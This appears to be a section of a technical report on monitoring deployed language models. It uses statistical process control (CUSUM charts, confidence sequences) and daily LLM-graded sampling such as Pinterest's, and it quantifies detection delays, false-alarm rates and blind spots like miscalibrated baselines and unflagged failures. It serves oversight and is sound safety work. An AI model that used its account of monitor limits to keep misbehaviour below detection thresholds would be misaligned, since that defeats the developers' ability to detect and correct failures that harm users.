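A developer has the graded conversations that outsiders lack, and can check the rate as often as it likes. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that monitoring a deployed model is a problem of statistical process control, which factories use to detect when a production line has gone wrong. In the rest of this section, an observation means one graded conversation.

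An ordinary significance test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the developer runs it once. If the developer instead tests all the data so far at the end of each of five weeks, and raises an alarm the first time the result is significant, the chance of a false alarm rises to 14%. This is lower than the 23% ($1 - 0.95^5$) that would apply if each test used only new data, because the tests share much of their data and so their results tend to agree. The chance rises to 19% after ten tests and 32% after fifty. If the testing continues indefinitely, a false alarm is certain eventually, because the running result fluctuates at random and will at some point cross any fixed limit.

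If the number of looks is fixed in advance, a stricter threshold solves the problem. Requiring 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96 at each of five looks keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. A developer who intends to monitor a model for as long as it is in service needs a method that works without a fixed number of looks.

### The cumulative sum

The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which Page published in 1954, keeps a running score of the evidence that a rate has risen. It works as follows:

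1. Choose the normal rate $p_0$ and a higher rate $p_1$ that would be worth detecting.
2. Give each conversation a score, the logarithm of how much more likely its result is at the higher rate than at the normal one. A conversation with the behaviour scores $\ln(p_1/p_0)$, which is positive. A clean one scores $\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$, which is slightly negative.
3. Add the score to the running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
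4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold $h$.

In symbols, with $s_n$ for the score of conversation $n$,

$$S_n = \max(0,\; S_{n-1} + s_n)$$

The reset lets the chart detect an increase quickly. Without it, months of normal behaviour would build up a large negative total, which a real increase would have to cancel before the chart could raise an alarm.

Suppose the normal rate is 100 per 100,000 and the developer wants to detect a doubling to 200. Each conversation with the behaviour adds 0.693 to the total, and each one without it subtracts about 0.001. The alarm sounds when the total reaches $\ln(1000)$, or 6.91, which means the recent results are a thousand times more likely at the doubled rate than at the normal one. At the normal rate, 6,900 conversations would contain about seven cases. Twenty cases in that many conversations would be enough to raise the total from zero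 to the threshold.

Once the rate has doubled, the total rises on average by

$$0.002 \times 0.693 - 0.998 \times 0.0010015 \approx 0.000387$$

per conversation. Dividing 6.91 by this gives an average delay of about 18,000 conversations. The exact figure for a total that starts at zero is slightly lower, about 16,000, mainly because the resets prevent early bad luck from setting the total back.

| Threshold | Average conversations to detect a doubling | Average conversations between false alarms |
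|---|---|---|
| ln(100) | 10,000 | 390,000 |
| ln(1,000) | 16,000 | 4.1 million |
| ln(10,000) | 22,000 | 41 million |
| ln(100,000) | 28,000 | 410 million |

*For a normal rate of 100 per 100,000, independent conversations and a total that starts at zero.*

Each step down the table makes false alarms ten times rarer and adds about 6,000 conversations to the delay. A developer who grades 10,000 conversations a day would detect a doubling in 1.6 days on average at the $\ln(1000)$ threshold, with a false alarm about every thirteen months. Twenty such charts, one for each behaviour on a list like OpenAI's for GPT-5.4, would give a false alarm about every three weeks. Raising the threshold to $\ln(10{,}000)$ would extend the time between false alarms to nearly seven months and the average delay to 2.2 days.

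The delay matters because the public keeps using the model. At 100 million conversations a week, a failure rate that stays doubled for 1.6 days causes about 23,000 extra failures. Grading ten times as many conversations would cut that to about 2,300, but false alarms would also be ten times as frequent unless the developer raised the threshold.

A chart designed to detect a doubling of the rate is slow to detect smaller changes. If the rate rises from 100 to 150, the average delay is about 56,000 conversations. If it rises to 400, the delay is about 3,900.

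The chart also depends on knowing the normal rate. If the true rate is 120 and the developer has set it at 100, false alarms come about every 400,000 conversations, ten times as often as planned. Ordinary variation between weeks can also cause unwanted alarms. With swings as large as those Williams and colleagues found within single GPT-5 models, many alarms would reflect real but temporary increases. A developer can reduce these alarms by setting $p_0$ near the top of the usual range, but the chart will then take longer to detect lasting changes.

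Using the wrong formula for the scores can also delay detection. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applied CUSUM within single answers to detect the point where a model starts to make things up. A version that assumed the data followed a bell curve took 41 tokens to raise the alarm. A version that learned its scores from examples took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases it detected, compared with 31 for a simpler detector with the same rate of false alarms.

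### Intervals that hold at every moment

CUSUM signals when to investigate but does not estimate the rate. To estimate it, a developer can use a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals updated after each conversation. There is a 95% chance that *all* of the intervals contain the true rate, so the developer can look every day, stop at any time and publish the latest interval without weakening the guarantee. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) lists confidence sequences among the existing tools for testing whether a model's risk stays acceptable throughout its deployment.

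One way to build them starts with a prior that the developer fixes before seeing the data. After $n$ conversations with $k$ cases, the interval contains every rate $p$ for which

$$P(k \mid p) > \frac{1}{20}\,\bar{P}(k)$$

Here $P(k \mid p)$ is the chance of $k$ cases at rate $p$, and $\bar{P}(k)$ is its average over the prior. The ratio $\bar{P}(k)/P(k \mid p)$ behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with £1 and bets at fair odds that $p$ is wrong. If $p$ is the true rate, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, however long the game lasts. The developer can therefore permanently exclude any rate whose ratio reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever excluding the true one.

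For the earlier example of 350 cases in 700,000 conversations, a confidence sequence using an exponential prior with a mean of 100 per 100,000 gives a range of about 41 to 60 per 100,000, compared with 45 to 55 for the ordinary interval. The confidence sequence is 1.8 times as wide because it has to remain valid each time the data are checked, not just this once.

The method assumes that the rate stays constant, so it detects changes poorly over a long record. If the rate doubles from 100 to 200 after a million conversations, the average over the whole record will be only 101.6 when CUSUM typically detects the change. A developer can use both, with CUSUM to detect changes and a new confidence sequence started after each confirmed one.

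### Daily samples

Both methods need a steady supply of graded conversations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable system that the social network Pinterest has run on its users' posts every day for more than a year. It measures the share of all views that go to posts breaking a given rule. For each rule, a language model labels a random sample of 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day, at about 5% of the cost of human reviewers. Pinterest previously measured these rates monthly or quarterly.

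Each label uses about 3,000 tokens of instructions, 400 tokens per image and up to 100 tokens of output. At the prices in the 2025 tracking study ($3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens), labelling a post with one image costs about 1.1 cents. Ten thousand labels a day would cost about $115, before bulk discounts. Long conversations would cost more to grade than posts.

Pinterest also uses a form of importance sampling. It samples posts more often if its existing safety models rate them as risky, and gives those posts less weight. In three policy areas, this made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample.

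Sampling more heavily from conversations that a classifier marks can increase the number of failures found much more than it improves precision. Suppose a million conversations contain 1,000 failures, and the classifier marks 10,000 conversations that contain 800 of them. A simple random sample of 10,000 would include about 10 failures and give a standard error of 32% of the rate. Taking half the sample from the marked conversations would find about 400 failures, but the standard error would still be 20% of the rate. Almost all of the remaining error comes from the 200 unmarked failures, because the sample would contain only about one of them, and that one would represent nearly 200 conversations.

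To smooth the daily figures, Dobi and colleagues compare one seven-day average with another. If the daily errors are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the smallest change that such a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting is

$$(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{7}}\;\sigma$$

At Pinterest this limit is between 5% and 6.5% of the average rate, depending on the rule. When a weekly shift exceeds it, the system alerts an engineer. Dobi and colleagues call the formula for the limit a best case, because neighbouring days resemble each other. If consecutive days had a correlation of 0.5, with a lower one between days further apart, the variance of a weekly average would be 2.4 times as large, and a limit of 6% would become about 9%.

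In many of Pinterest's policy areas, however, borderline labelling decisions and changes in the mix of topics affect the daily figures more than sampling error does. The grader can also change, because it is usually a hosted model that its provider may update. Pinterest keeps the grader on one version where it can, sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers, and periodically tests the grader on posts that experts have labelled.
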